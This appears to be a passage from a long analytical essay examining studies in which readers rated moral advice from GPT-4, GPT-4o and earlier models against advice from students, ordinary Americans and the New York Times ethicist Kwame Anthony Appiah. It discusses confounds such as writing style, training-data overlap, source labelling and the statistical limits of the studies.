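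The model's arguments used more moral words than the human ones but changed people's opinions about as much, so the extra words brought no visible advantage. Carrasco-Farré makes no causal claim and suggests that difficult prose may have cancelled out a benefit from moral language. No one in that experiment rated the moral quality of a text.

A count of moral words also mixes style with substance. "Suffering" appears 111 times in the data for the model's arguments and 9 times in the data for the human ones. In an argument for lab-grown meat, animal suffering may well be the best reason, and leaving it out makes the argument worse as well as plainer. "Dignity", which appears 60 times in the model's data and 9 times in the human data, can be a reason or just decoration, and you have to read the sentence to tell which.

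Good prose might also raise moral ratings indirectly, by making its author seem intelligent. GPT-4's lead over the students was largest on intelligence, and people seem to infer morality from intelligence in machines. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, some participants read that experts expected AI to become highly intelligent, and others read that experts expected it never to match human intelligence. Describing AI as more intelligent led people to expect it to be more moral. But the researchers told participants how intelligent AI would be, so the experiment didn't test whether good prose makes an author seem intelligent.

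Liew and colleagues found a similar association in a survey. They asked 758 people in Malaysia, most of them students under 21, to imagine asking a chatbot for advice on subjects such as abortion or a conflict between religious belief and personal choice. Respondents who found chatbots more intelligent or more likeable also tended to think them more moral, but both associations were small. The statistical model accounts for 30.6 per cent of the variation in perceived morality, and the reported effect size implies that it would still account for about 28 per cent without perceived intelligence.

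Nobody in the survey read two versions of the same text, and it is unclear which impression came first. A person who likes chatbots may rate them highly on everything. The researchers also dropped a question directly about style, on whether chatbots "communicate smoothly and elegantly", because it fitted poorly with the others on its scale. Liew and colleagues nevertheless suggest that polished language may do more than the quality of the reasoning to make language models seem morally credible. They cite Carrasco-Farré, among others, in support, but that analysis contains no ratings of moral credibility.

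### Clarity as part of a good explanation

The argument from style can go too far, because good writing may deserve some of the credit readers give it. An explanation is supposed to make someone understand, so it partly fails if readers can't find the reasons in it. And if GPT-4 noticed relevant considerations that the students missed, readers who preferred its answer for that reason were responding to its quality, not its style.

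Some vocabulary is also necessary to the meaning. "He coerced her into signing" implies that she had no real choice, which "he got her to sign" leaves out. A rewriter who chose the second because it sounded plainer would remove the reason the act was wrong. Still, most reasons can be restated in a different style. GPT-4's remark about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy could become "nobody should have to fear for his life in an alley, even if the gun never goes off" without losing its point.

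Aharoni and colleagues asked both which explanation was more rational and which author was more virtuous. Clarity is a fair reason to judge an explanation more rational, because disorder makes reasoning harder to follow and sometimes makes it worse. It is a much weaker reason to judge an author more virtuous. A nurse who sees that a patient is frightened and stays with him after her shift ends may be unable to write a tidy paragraph about why she did it.

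Giving more reasons does not always improve an explanation. Leaving a small child in a hot car is wrong because the child may die. Someone who adds that it also sets a bad example to other drivers makes us doubt that he has grasped the first reason. GPT-4's remarks on the social harm of drugs in the robbery case have a little of this fault. Readers who favor explanations with more reasons may therefore overlook how well the author has weighed them.

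Clear writing is also some evidence of clear thinking when the author is human, but language models write fluently whether or not they have the right answer. When Steyvers and colleagues showed people explanations that the models wrote without instructions about length or confidence, participants scored only about 0.6 at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. These probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

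The readers who compared GPT-4 with the students may have taken clear writing as a sign of good judgement. That rule works fairly well for people, and hardly any of the readers suspected that one of the two authors was a machine.

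## GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

GPT-4 had beaten students who were beginners in philosophy, and Aharoni and colleagues recommended testing it against more expert opponents. A month after their article appeared, Danica Dillion, a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, posted a preprint with Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray. They compared moral advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who teaches philosophy and law at New York University and answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a weekly column in the *New York Times Magazine*. Americans rated the model's advice slightly higher. *Scientific Reports* published the work in February 2025, with noticeably more cautious claims.

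### GPT-3.5 and a sample of Americans

The first of their two studies compared explanations from an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with explanations from a representative sample of Americans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. They also agreed with its assessments slightly more often than with other people's.

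A representative sample's answers are probably easier to beat than the ones GPT-4 was compared with. Aharoni and colleagues kept only the best student answers, whereas a representative sample includes people who dislike writing and people who rush through the survey.

Raters may also have agreed more with GPT-3.5 than with individual Americans partly because it gave the majority verdict more often. Suppose 70 per cent of Americans condemn an act and 30 per cent excuse it. A model that always gives the majority verdict will agree with 70 per cent of raters. A randomly chosen American will agree with a randomly chosen rater only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), because that person sometimes belongs to the minority. The model would then lead by 12 percentage points without having reasoned any better. This example doesn't show that GPT-3.5 did give the majority verdict more often,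 but a system that learns from the writing of a great many people might well do so.

### Fifty dilemmas from The Ethicist

In the second study, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and Appiah on 50 dilemmas from the column. These are harder than the robbery at gunpoint, since people seldom write to a newspaper about cases with an obvious answer. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) drew on the same column in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, and mention letters about infidelity and about moving somebody's unattended beach gear. Fifty dilemmas are also a better basis for generalising than ten. But all the human advice came from Appiah, so the study can't show how ethicists in general compare with GPT-4o, although The Decoder's headline refers to "ethicists".

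Dillion and colleagues report that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than Appiah's, according to the published article's abstract, reproduced in Ethical Psychology's blog post *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). Accounts of the ratings for nuance differ. The Decoder reports no significant difference, while a Scientific American opinion piece, *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, says readers preferred the model on nuance too. The Decoder is more likely to be right, because the abstracts of both the preprint and the published article don't list nuance among the qualities on which GPT-4o won. Appiah therefore probably had no clear lead on nuance, though a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two were equal.

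The abstract gives no figure for "slightly", and statistical significance does not show how large the difference was. If 450 readers had each given GPT-4o one rating and another 450 had each given Appiah one, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations between the averages would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen rating of GPT-4o would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of Appiah about 54 times in 100. The study may have arranged its ratings differently, but the example gives an idea of how small a difference 900 people can detect.

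A slight lead is enough to pass the comparative moral Turing test. Readers did not know that an AI system had written some of the advice, but in both studies they often identified it, according to The Decoder. The models therefore seem to have failed the test of indistinguishability, as GPT-4 did. However, The Decoder gives no rate, and someone guessing between two sources would be right half the time. Other evidence is mixed. Meincke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Howe and colleagues in which people could not tell ChatGPT's advice from that of professional columnists, including The Ethicist, but still preferred ChatGPT's.

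### Moral and positive words

Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's advice used more moral and more positive language than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that this could explain part of the model's lead but was not the only factor.

To measure how much the wording contributed to GPT-4o's lead, researchers would have to compare the lead before and after controlling for wording. If GPT-4o led by 0.3 points overall but by only 0.2 points among texts with equally moral and positive vocabulary, the wording would account for a third of the lead in a statistical sense. The Decoder doesn't report this share, and even an exact figure would be easy to misread. The remaining two thirds would not all be due to reasoning, because a count of moral and positive words doesn't measure length, order or directness.

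Not all of the first third would be due to style, either. If a woman asks whether she was wrong to tell her father's doctor that he still drives at night, the reply "You were right to worry about him" uses positive language, but it also gives a verdict, which may be correct. Moral vocabulary can also give a reason, as Carrasco-Farré's counts of "suffering" and "dignity" showed.

Positive language might also be a sign of leniency. If GPT-4o reassured correspondents whom Appiah criticised, readers may have preferred the kinder verdict. It would help to compare the two sets of ratings separately for letters where their verdicts agreed and letters where they differed. If readers rated GPT-4o higher only where it was more lenient, the ratings would be weak evidence of its expertise.

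### From higher ratings to expertise

The preprint was titled *Large Language Models as Moral Experts? GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance*. Its abstract, reproduced in another blog post, Ethical Psychology's *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?* (2024), concludes that language models "have, in some respects, achieved a level of moral expertise". The published abstract instead states that readers "may increasingly view" the output of language models as a viable source of moral expertise. It also replaces the claim that the models "outperformed" Appiah and the sample of Americans with the claim that participants "perceived" them as surpassing both.

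The published wording is better, because readers' perceptions are what the study measured. The argument in the preprint's abstract goes roughly like this:

1. Moral expertise requires judgements that match people's own, and also clear and trustworthy moral reasoning.
2. Earlier work suggests that language models' judgements match people's well.
3. Readers rate the advice of a language model as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert's.
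4. Therefore, language models have in some respects achieved moral expertise.

The first premise states only a necessary condition for expertise, so something could meet it without being an expert. The words "in some respects" may fix this. A more serious problem is that "trustworthy" changes its meaning between the first premise and the third. Expertise requires reasoning that deserves trust, whereas the ratings show which advice readers trust, and people can trust advice that doesn't deserve it, as a swindler's victims do.

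The argument therefore depends on another premise, that readers' ratings follow the quality of moral reasoning fairly closely, which the study can't establish. If readers prefer GPT-4o to a professional ethicist, either GPT-4o gives better advice or readers fail to recognise the better advice, and the ratings alone fit both explanations. It would help to check whether the same readers rate trained philosophers above other people when they don't know who wrote what. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), in which human raters compare people's answers with those of language models, includes this among its hypotheses. Even higher ratings for philosophers would leave some doubt, since philosophers may also write better.

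In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, calls it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgement of casual online raters is more reliable than Appiah's. He points out that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right answer. Someone who reads a question and its answers quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and hard.

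The judgment of 900 people is more reliable than one person's only if their mistakes tend to cancel out. When readers share a weakness, such as a liking for reassurance, a larger sample makes the wrong result more likely. Suppose one of two answers contains a subtle flaw that makes it more appealing, so that each reader has only a 45 per cent chance of choosing the better answer. If 101 readers choose independently, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time. With 901 readers, it will be right about once in 800 times.

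Marcus's criticism shows that the ratings don't establish that GPT-4o's advice was better, but it gives no reason to think that Appiah's was, since long and earnest thought can end in a bad answer. If a dilemma had no better or worse answers, Appiah's judgement could not be more reliable than anyone else's. Marcus says only that the answers are not straightforward, which allows for expertise. But someone would then have to explain what makes one answer better than another, and deferring to Appiah would not do that.

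Appiah may also be an expert on ethics without being especially good at giving advice. Scientific American's opinion piece describes experiments in which people learned to play a word-search game. Those advised by top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers, perhaps because people who do something well don't always know how they do it. The comparison is imperfect, since moral philosophers explain their reasoning for a living. Still, giving better newspaper advice than a philosopher doesn't show that a machine understands ethics as well as he does.

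### Columns GPT-4o may have read

Meincke and colleagues object that GPT-4o's training text may have included some of the columns Dillion and colleagues used to test it. At least some of those columns were published before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. GPT-4o could therefore have learned from Appiah's published answers to the same letters, though the dates don't prove that it did.

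Simple memorisation would not explain the result. If GPT-4o had reproduced Appiah's answers, the two texts would have been nearly the same, and readers would have had little reason to prefer either. GPT-4o might more plausibly have reused the considerations Appiah found and put them in language that readers like better. It would then deserve credit for the writing, but the moral insight would be Appiah's. The objection therefore weakens the claim of expertise more than the finding that readers preferred GPT-4o.

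Researchers can avoid the overlap by using letters published after the model's training ended. Meincke and colleagues did this with GPT-4, giving it one of Appiah's replies as a style example, and blind readers rated its replies and Appiah's about equally useful. This fits the suspicion that memory or style had helped GPT-4o. But they also used a different model and asked readers a different question, so we can't tell which change mattered.

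Using new letters does not completely remove Appiah's influence, because GPT-4 was trained on many of his earlier columns. Christian Terwiesch, one of Meincke's co-authors, told Scientific American that "it had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". This is not a strong reason to discount GPT-4's answers. Philosophy students also learn by reading better philosophers, and nobody discounts a good essay for that reason, provided that the student can handle a case the teacher never discussed.

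Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told the same magazine that language models have a "superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations", since a human can learn from only so many books and social experiences. Wide reading should certainly help a model find considerations that one person would miss, but it is less obvious that it helps the model weigh them. For example, someone who has read every argument for and against telling a friend about her husband's affair may still not know whether to tell her.

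### Advice for one person and a column for many

Appiah's columns and GPT-4o's answers may also have had different purposes. An advice columnist addresses one person but writes for a large audience, most of whom don't have the problem. A column may therefore also aim to entertain, which private advice doesn't need to do. Scientific American remarks that Ask Ann Landers "entertained" North American readers for half a century.

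A man might ask a newspaper columnist whether he must tell his sister that their late mother lent him money. The columnist might use his letter to discuss what siblings owe each other, because that will interest readers who have no such debt. An adviser writing only to him might tell him to mention the loan before the lawyer does, and suggest how to begin. The discussion of siblings might be the best part of the column, but it may look like a digression to someone judging which text gives better advice.

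This could have put Appiah at a disadvantage, but the size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain. A column is written by a practised writer and usually edited. The raters were also strangers to the problem, so they were more like newspaper readers than the letter-writer. Meincke and colleagues tried to reduce this difference in their main study by telling participants to imagine themselves as the letter-writer. A more direct solution would be to have the ethicist answer some letters privately, or to have the model write a column, so that both wrote for the same audience.

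### Newer models

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with stronger models, but a limited search found no study that repeated either experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Meincke and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2025. They told Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's publication, that they would be curious to see whether the results would change now.

The studies closest to such a repetition compare newer models with ordinary people rather than a newspaper ethicist. *Discerning What Matters* compared models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with 22 people recruited online, who wrote answers to 12 short cases. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), the models performed at or above human level under favourable conditions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores answers from 0 to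 100 on criteria from three traditions in moral philosophy. GPT-5 averaged 89.17, Claude Sonnet 4.5 83.06 and humans 74.49. The gap between GPT-5 and the humans was widest on practical wisdom (79.38 against 58.75), the criterion on which the humans did worst. These scores suggest that newer models would do well against ordinary people, but they don't show how readers would compare those models with Appiah.

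Newer models that reason better would not necessarily have a larger lead over the ethicist, because readers' ratings also depend on how a model writes. Zhu and Lazar point to earlier work showing that the later stages of training affect how wordy and how flattering a model's answers are.

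## Business students, scholars and clergy as judges

Before GPT-4o existed, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with newspaper columnists in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They had GPT-4 answer 50 questions from ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. About 400 people each read one question with both answers, unlabelled, and chose which answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better overall. They chose ChatGPT's answer more often on all five measures.

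ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long as the columnists' (281 words against 142). The researchers ran a second survey of about 400 people, for which they told ChatGPT to write no more than the columnist had. The average lengths then differed by one word, and ChatGPT still won on all five questions, so length can't explain the whole preference. The reported test statistic implies that about 73 per cent of readers thought ChatGPT's answer was better overall.

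Readers could not reliably pick out the computer's answer. In the first survey 54 per cent were right, and in the second 49 per cent. Yet 77 per cent of readers in the first survey and 85 per cent in the second chose a human to answer a question of their own.

### Twenty new letters to The Ethicist

Howe's readers, like Dillion's, had no special training in ethics, and such readers may miss a subtle flaw in an argument. Meincke and colleagues therefore recruited three panels for a pilot study in autumn 2023. The first two were 100 people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 69 MBA students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The third was made up of 18 experts: 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi.

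The panels judged Appiah's and GPT-4's replies to 20 letters published in The Ethicist between May and August 2023, too late for his answers to be in GPT-4's training data.

Terwiesch and Meincke first reported the pilot in the working paper *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023). To produce GPT-4's replies, they told the model that it was an ethicist answering readers' questions and gave it one of Appiah's columns as an example of the style. They then revised these instructions until its replies matched Appiah's in length and paragraphing. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343.

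Meincke and colleagues believe that this consistency of style allows a comparison of "quality alone". According to the working paper, however, the revisions were meant only to improve the format, and nobody analysed the replies in any other way. The one GPT-4 reply printed there does not read much like Appiah. It answers a man who receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund and has let his spouse, a doctor, believe for 15 years that he works as a consultant. GPT-4 begins by calling this "an ethical quandary, one that swirls around issues" of honesty. Appiah's sample column begins with the Jewish law on disinheriting a child, which he had checked with a scholar. He then asks whether the parents' plan is wise or decent, and fears it is neither.

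GPT-4's reply does give a good reason for telling the spouse: the secret has prevented the spouse from making informed decisions about their life together, including how hard to work. But the reply doesn't address the man's statement that he has often told his spouse there is no need to work, which bears directly on this reason. GPT-4 also suggests that he may have kept quiet in order to be loved for himself, but the only reason in his letter is that his family has always advised against disclosure. An expert judge should check the reply against the letter, even though someone rating it for usefulness might not.

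The sample column may also have taught GPT-4 some of Appiah's method of reasoning, such as setting aside what religious law permits to address what he calls the real question. The attempt to match style may therefore have removed some differences in reasoning, while some differences in wording remained. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and delivery of the advice together, and they recommend separating the two in future research.

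### Eleven experts

The pilot used two tasks, and in both the raters did not know who wrote each reply. Some raters saw one reply at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4 and Appiah both averaged about 5, and GPT-4's lead of 0.11 points was not significant (*d* = 0.08, 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.30 standard deviations). Appiah is therefore unlikely to have an advantage of more than about a quarter of a point.

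Other raters saw both replies and had to choose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's in 57 per cent of comparisons. A forced choice can reveal a small preference that does not show up in scores, since a rater who would give both replies a 5 still has to pick one.

| Panel | Choices | Share for GPT-4 | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 517 | 59.6% | 53–68% |
| MBA students | 263 | 51.3% | 43–60% |
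| Experts | 110 | 55.5% | 34–75% |

The intervals in the last column come from the published odds ratios. Here the odds ratio is the number of choices for GPT-4 per choice for Appiah, so 1 means an even split. For the experts the estimate was 1.23, with an interval from 0.51 to 3.00. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the share: 0.51 / 1.51 is 34 per cent, and 3 / 4 is 75 per cent. (For the MBA students, the article prints 0.95 as the lower limit of the odds ratio, but its own log-odds figures give 0.75, which the table uses.)

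The experts' result is therefore compatible with a stronger preference for GPT-4 than the public's, and also with experts choosing Appiah two times out of three. The interval is too wide to support Meincke and colleagues' claim that their pilot established that experts judge the two kinds of advice "equally valuable".

The interval is wide because only 11 experts made the 110 choices. (Six others did the scoring task, and one did not respond.) If one professor dislikes GPT-4's manner, that may affect all ten of her choices, so they are weaker evidence than ten choices by ten different professors. If the choices had all been independent, the interval would have run from about 46 to 65 per cent. The actual interval is about as wide as roughly 20 independent choices would give. Narrowing it to about five points either side of the estimate would require more than 200 experts, and probably more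 letters.

The MBA students' result is somewhat clearer because their interval rules out a strong preference for GPT-4. But they may not have differed from the public, since a rough comparison of the two estimates gives a *p*-value of about 0.11. It is also doubtful whether they count as experts. Meincke and colleagues describe them as future leaders trained to handle decisions with competing interests, which is not the same as training in ethics. Terwiesch taught the class they came from.

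The researchers found their experts mainly through personal networks. The working paper describes the academics as specialists in ethics and decision-making, but someone who studies how people make decisions may know little about ethics. A pastor has probably advised many more unhappy spouses than a professor of ethics has, so he may be better at judging whether advice is useful but worse at judging whether its argument holds. A larger study could report the results for scholars and clergy separately.

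Clinicians have also rated GPT-4's advice well. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to compare it with advice that experts gave to readers of a Swedish newspaper. The clinicians rated GPT-4 higher on two of three kinds of empathy and found no significant difference in scientific quality. They could not tell which advice came from GPT-4, but they strongly favoured whatever they believed an expert had written. The researchers had planned for at least 64 clinicians but stopped early, so they could have missed a small difference in quality.

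Experts and the public sometimes disagree. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026) describes a comparison of answers to questions about sleep. Lay people found ChatGPT more helpful than sleep specialists, while professionals found the specialists more helpful. Both groups thought ChatGPT was more empathetic. This would make sense if lay readers judge mainly by manner, while professionals can also check the content.

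Experts can sometimes check the content of moral advice, too. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* reports that chatbots suggested leaving a decision about a patient's care to the doctors or the hospital's ethics committee. Kenneth Goodman, the human ethicist in the comparison, objected that only a surrogate, who stands in for the patient, may make such a decision. If the patient has not appointed one, he noted, the law typically requires the hospital to find one among family and friends. A lay reader could easily find the chatbots' suggestion prudent. Few letters to The Ethicist depend on such a rule, however, so it is less clear what an expert would notice in them that a thoughtful lay reader would miss.

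### Choosing an adviser and choosing a text

For their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues again recruited members of the public, to test whether people would accept moral advice from a machine. They expected some *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does as well as a person. The journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. They divided 642 people from Prolific into three groups, and each person considered five of the 20 letters.

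| Group | What people saw | What they had to choose | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | The letter only | Whether to receive advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Sources shown | The letter and both replies, labelled | Which reply was more useful to the letter-writer | 46.8% |
| Sources hidden | The letter and both replies, unlabelled | Which reply was more useful to the letter-writer | 53.7% |

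The two groups behind the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent answered different questions. The first chose an adviser, while the second chose between two finished texts. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the preference for a human falls "because they see the quality of the AI". But Meincke and colleagues had registered a slightly different wording for the second group, and they acknowledge in the article that the change of emphasis may explain some of the rise.

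The change of question could even explain the whole difference in Meincke's experiment, judging by the earlier survey of advice columns. When the answers were of equal length, about 73 per cent of Howe and colleagues' readers preferred ChatGPT's text, but only 15 per cent wanted a computer to answer a question of their own. The same people gave both answers within minutes, so nothing they learned in between can explain the 58-point gap. Those readers did not know that a computer had written the text they preferred. Howe and colleagues suggest that telling them might have made them more willing to consult one, but the change of question in Meincke's experiment has to explain only 19 points.

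A better test would show people both replies with their sources and then ask whom they would consult about the next letter. Some increase seems likely even then. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, and trust utilitarian advisers less. Someone who expects a cold cost-benefit calculation may be pleasantly surprised by a sympathetic reply about a marriage.

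The second and third groups read the same replies and answered the same question, so the changed wording does not affect the comparison between them. Only the labels differed, so the fall from 53.7 to 46.8 per cent, about seven choices in every hundred, measures the effect of disclosing the source. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the odds ratio was 1.38, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.73. *Me vs. the machine?* reports a similar pattern for advice in general, with people rating ChatGPT's advice more favourably only when nobody told them where it came from.

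Meincke and colleagues call the share of people in each group who chose the human's reply algorithm aversion, and they say it fell from 72.6 to 53.2 and then to 46.3 per cent. The last figure can't measure aversion to an algorithm, because the readers in that group did not know which reply came from one. Those who chose Appiah's reply found it more useful. Most of the 53.2 per cent would presumably have chosen it without labels too.

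Even the seven points may not be mainly due to aversion. Participants also rated how useful each reply was, and average scores can be estimated from the published model. GPT-4's average was 5.05 when the source was hidden and 4.90 when it was shown, while Appiah's rose from 4.94 to 5.18. On these estimates, the labels raised Appiah's scores by more (0.24 points) than they lowered GPT-4's (0.15 points). That difference is small and could be due to chance, but respect for a named expert fits the data at least as well as dislike of an algorithm.

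Such respect may be reasonable. Readers can check some things about a reply, such as whether it answers the question, but they must take others on trust, such as whether the writer has considered the strongest objection. A philosopher's record is evidence about the things readers can't check. Meincke and colleagues write that people discount the advice "only because it was generated by AI". They consider letting users engage with the arguments before learning the source, but warn that this raises questions about manipulation. The delay might help users judge the arguments on their merits, but it would also withhold information they might reasonably want when deciding how far to rely on them.

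### Four letters on which GPT-4 lost ground

The letter affected judges' choices more than the source label did. The published model implies that, with sources hidden, GPT-4 would win about 54 per cent of choices on an average letter, about 39 per cent on a letter one standard deviation less favourable to it, and about 69 per cent on a letter one standard deviation more favourable. With so much variation, 20 letters are too few to show that GPT-4's small lead would hold on another 20.

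For four of the letters, people who chose after reading the labelled replies were less likely to pick the AI than people who chose before reading anything. One letter was about people who arrive early at the beach, reserve a place with their belongings and then leave. Another was about paying admission to a historical site owned by the Sons of Confederate Veterans. If the working paper's numbering still applies, the other two were about the reward for a stolen bicycle returned in intimidating circumstances and a department head who wondered whether to use ChatGPT for administrative work.

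Meincke and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that these letters were less emotional than the others, some of which were about infidelity. The second is that Appiah told the correspondents clearly what to do, whereas GPT-4's advice was more abstract. For instance, a person who wants to put her towel where someone left an empty chair three hours ago needs to know whether she may move the chair, and a general discussion of fairness in shared spaces might not tell her.

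The second explanation is attractive because vagueness in an adviser is a moral fault as well as a practical one. An adviser who never decides between the considerations cannot be shown to be wrong. If readers preferred Appiah because he took a position, they were responding to part of moral competence.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The researchers looked for common features after they knew which four letters stood out, and those letters share two features, so either could be responsible. Abstractness alone can't be enough, because GPT-4's reply about the trust fund never plainly tells the man to confess and only refers at the end to an "inevitable conversation", yet his letter was not among the four. People may also have been more willing to consult a machine about a beach chair than about a marriage to begin with, so their willingness could fall further. The comparison is also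 between the first two groups, so it has the same problem of changed wording. The researchers could test their idea by asking new raters to score how clearly each of the 40 replies tells the letter writer what to do, and checking whether the clearer reply tended to win.

According to Terwiesch, Appiah attributed the overall result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". Advice close to that average would do well in a study that averages readers' scores. For example, Appiah might tell the man with the trust fund to confess tonight and hand over the bank statements. If half the readers gave this advice 7 and half gave it 3, it would score 5, the same as a reply that everyone found moderately useful. Terwiesch and Meincke recognise that averaging penalises controversial advice. They suggest that somebody with a dilemma might do better with two replies, one worth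 7 and one worth 1, than with a single reply worth 5, since bad advice is easy to ignore, but this is true only if the person can tell which reply is bad.

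## What readers do when they guess the source

Readers who don't know who wrote a text can still guess, and their guess may correlate with how they judge it. Hardly any of Aharoni and colleagues' readers suspected a machine during the blind rating. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) warned 230 readers, mostly in Britain, that an AI might have written any of the answers. They asked the readers to guess the source of each answer and to say whether they agreed with it. Overall, readers agreed more with answers they attributed to humans. In one class of moral cases, they also agreed more with answers that a machine had in fact written.

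### The trolley and the footbridge

The researchers used 60 scenarios from earlier work in moral psychology, each about whether an action is appropriate. Some are non-moral, such as one about whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer.

In the impersonal moral scenarios, the harm is indirect. The standard example is the trolley case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it towards one. In the personal moral scenarios, you do the harm with your own hands, as in the footbridge case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push somebody off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, but people are less willing to push than to divert.

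Thirty people answered the scenarios with a yes or no and a reason. Two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003, answered each scenario 30 times. The researchers dropped answers that took no clear side and made two collections, each with the human answers and one model's answers. The davinci-002 collection was judged by 77 readers and the davinci-003 collection by another 76. Each reader saw 45 or 46 answers and earned a small bonus for every correct guess about the source.

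Readers identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time in the davinci-002 collection and 71 per cent of the time in the davinci-003 collection. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so both models failed the test of indistinguishability. The newer model was, if anything, easier to identify.

An answer scored 1 for agreement if the reader accepted both its verdict and its reasons, 0.5 if the reader accepted only one, and 0 if neither. The table gives the gaps in agreement and their sizes in standard deviations.

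| Scenarios | By actual source | By the reader's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Human answers ahead (0.58) | "Human" guesses ahead (0.67) |
| Impersonal moral | No reliable difference | "Human" guesses ahead (0.31) |
| Personal moral | Machine answers ahead, but reliably only for davinci-003 (0.67) | "Human" guesses ahead, but reliably only for davinci-002 (0.84) |

A model passes the comparative moral Turing test if it at least ties with humans, so the models passed in both classes of moral scenario. Humans did better on buying computers, but that doesn't count against the models because buying a computer isn't a moral decision.

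Davinci-003 may have led in the personal cases mainly because it gave the majority verdict more often, rather than because it argued better. Half of the agreement score depends on the verdict. Davinci-003 was less likely than the human writers to endorse harm in these cases, and most people also refuse to push the man off the bridge. GPT-3.5 may have had the same advantage over the sample of Americans. Garcia and colleagues suggest instead that readers may value deliberate reasoning when a case is hard. Comparing only answers that reach the same verdict could test this.

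### Preferring the machine and marking it down

Garcia and colleagues describe a paradox in which readers prefer the machine's answers to the hardest moral cases but don't believe that a machine wrote them. In those cases, however, the two findings come from different groups of readers. People who read davinci-003's answers preferred them, but did not reliably rate answers lower when they thought a machine had written them. The Bayes factor for such a bias was 0.16, which means the data were about six times as probable without the bias as with it. People who read davinci-002's answers did show the bias, but their preference for the machine's answers was not statistically significant. The researchers list this split among their limitations, though they call the bias "systematic" in their abstract.

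Both tendencies could occur in the same readers without contradicting each other, because readers often guess wrong. The following table uses invented numbers, in which a human wrote 100 of the answers, a machine wrote the other 100, and readers guess correctly 70 per cent of the time. The percentages show how often readers agree with the answers.

| Invented numbers | Reader guesses "human" | Reader guesses "machine" | All guesses |
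|---|---|---|---|
| **Human wrote it** | 70 answers, 60% | 30 answers, 40% | 54% |
| **Machine wrote it** | 30 answers, 80% | 70 answers, 60% | 66% |
| **Both sources** | 66% | 54% | |

Readers agree with the machine's answers 20 percentage points more often than with the human ones, whichever source they guess. They also agree 20 points more often when they think a human wrote the answer, regardless of who did. When we sort the answers only by actual source, readers agree with the machine's 66% of the time and the human ones 54% of the time. Sorting only by guess gives 66% for answers they think are human and 54% for those they think are the machine's.

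Both leads are 12 points rather than 20 because readers guess "machine" for most of the machine's answers, which then miss the bonus for seeming human. Let *q* be the machine's advantage in quality, *b* the bonus for seeming human, and *p* the share of correct guesses. With equal numbers of answers from each source, the machine's overall lead is *q* − *b*(2*p* − 1), which here is 20 − 20 × 0.4 = 12. The lead for "human" guesses is *b* − *q*(2*p* − 1), also 12. If readers always guessed correctly, *p* would be 1 and the two leads would be *q* − *b* and *b* − *q*, so they could not both be positive. If *p* rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the machine's overall lead would shrink from 12 points to 4, although the quality of its answers would not change.

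### Which comes first, the guess or the agreement

That calculation assumes that the guess affects agreement, but readers may also base their guess on whether they agree. Somebody who finds an answer to the footbridge case callous might conclude that a machine wrote it.

In Garcia and colleagues' study, each answer seems to have gone to only one reader, since 77 readers with 46 answers each account for exactly the 3,542 answers in the davinci-002 collection. The design therefore doesn't allow a comparison between a reader who thought an answer was human and one who thought the same answer was a machine's. The answers that people attributed to humans may have been easier to agree with, whoever readers thought had written them.

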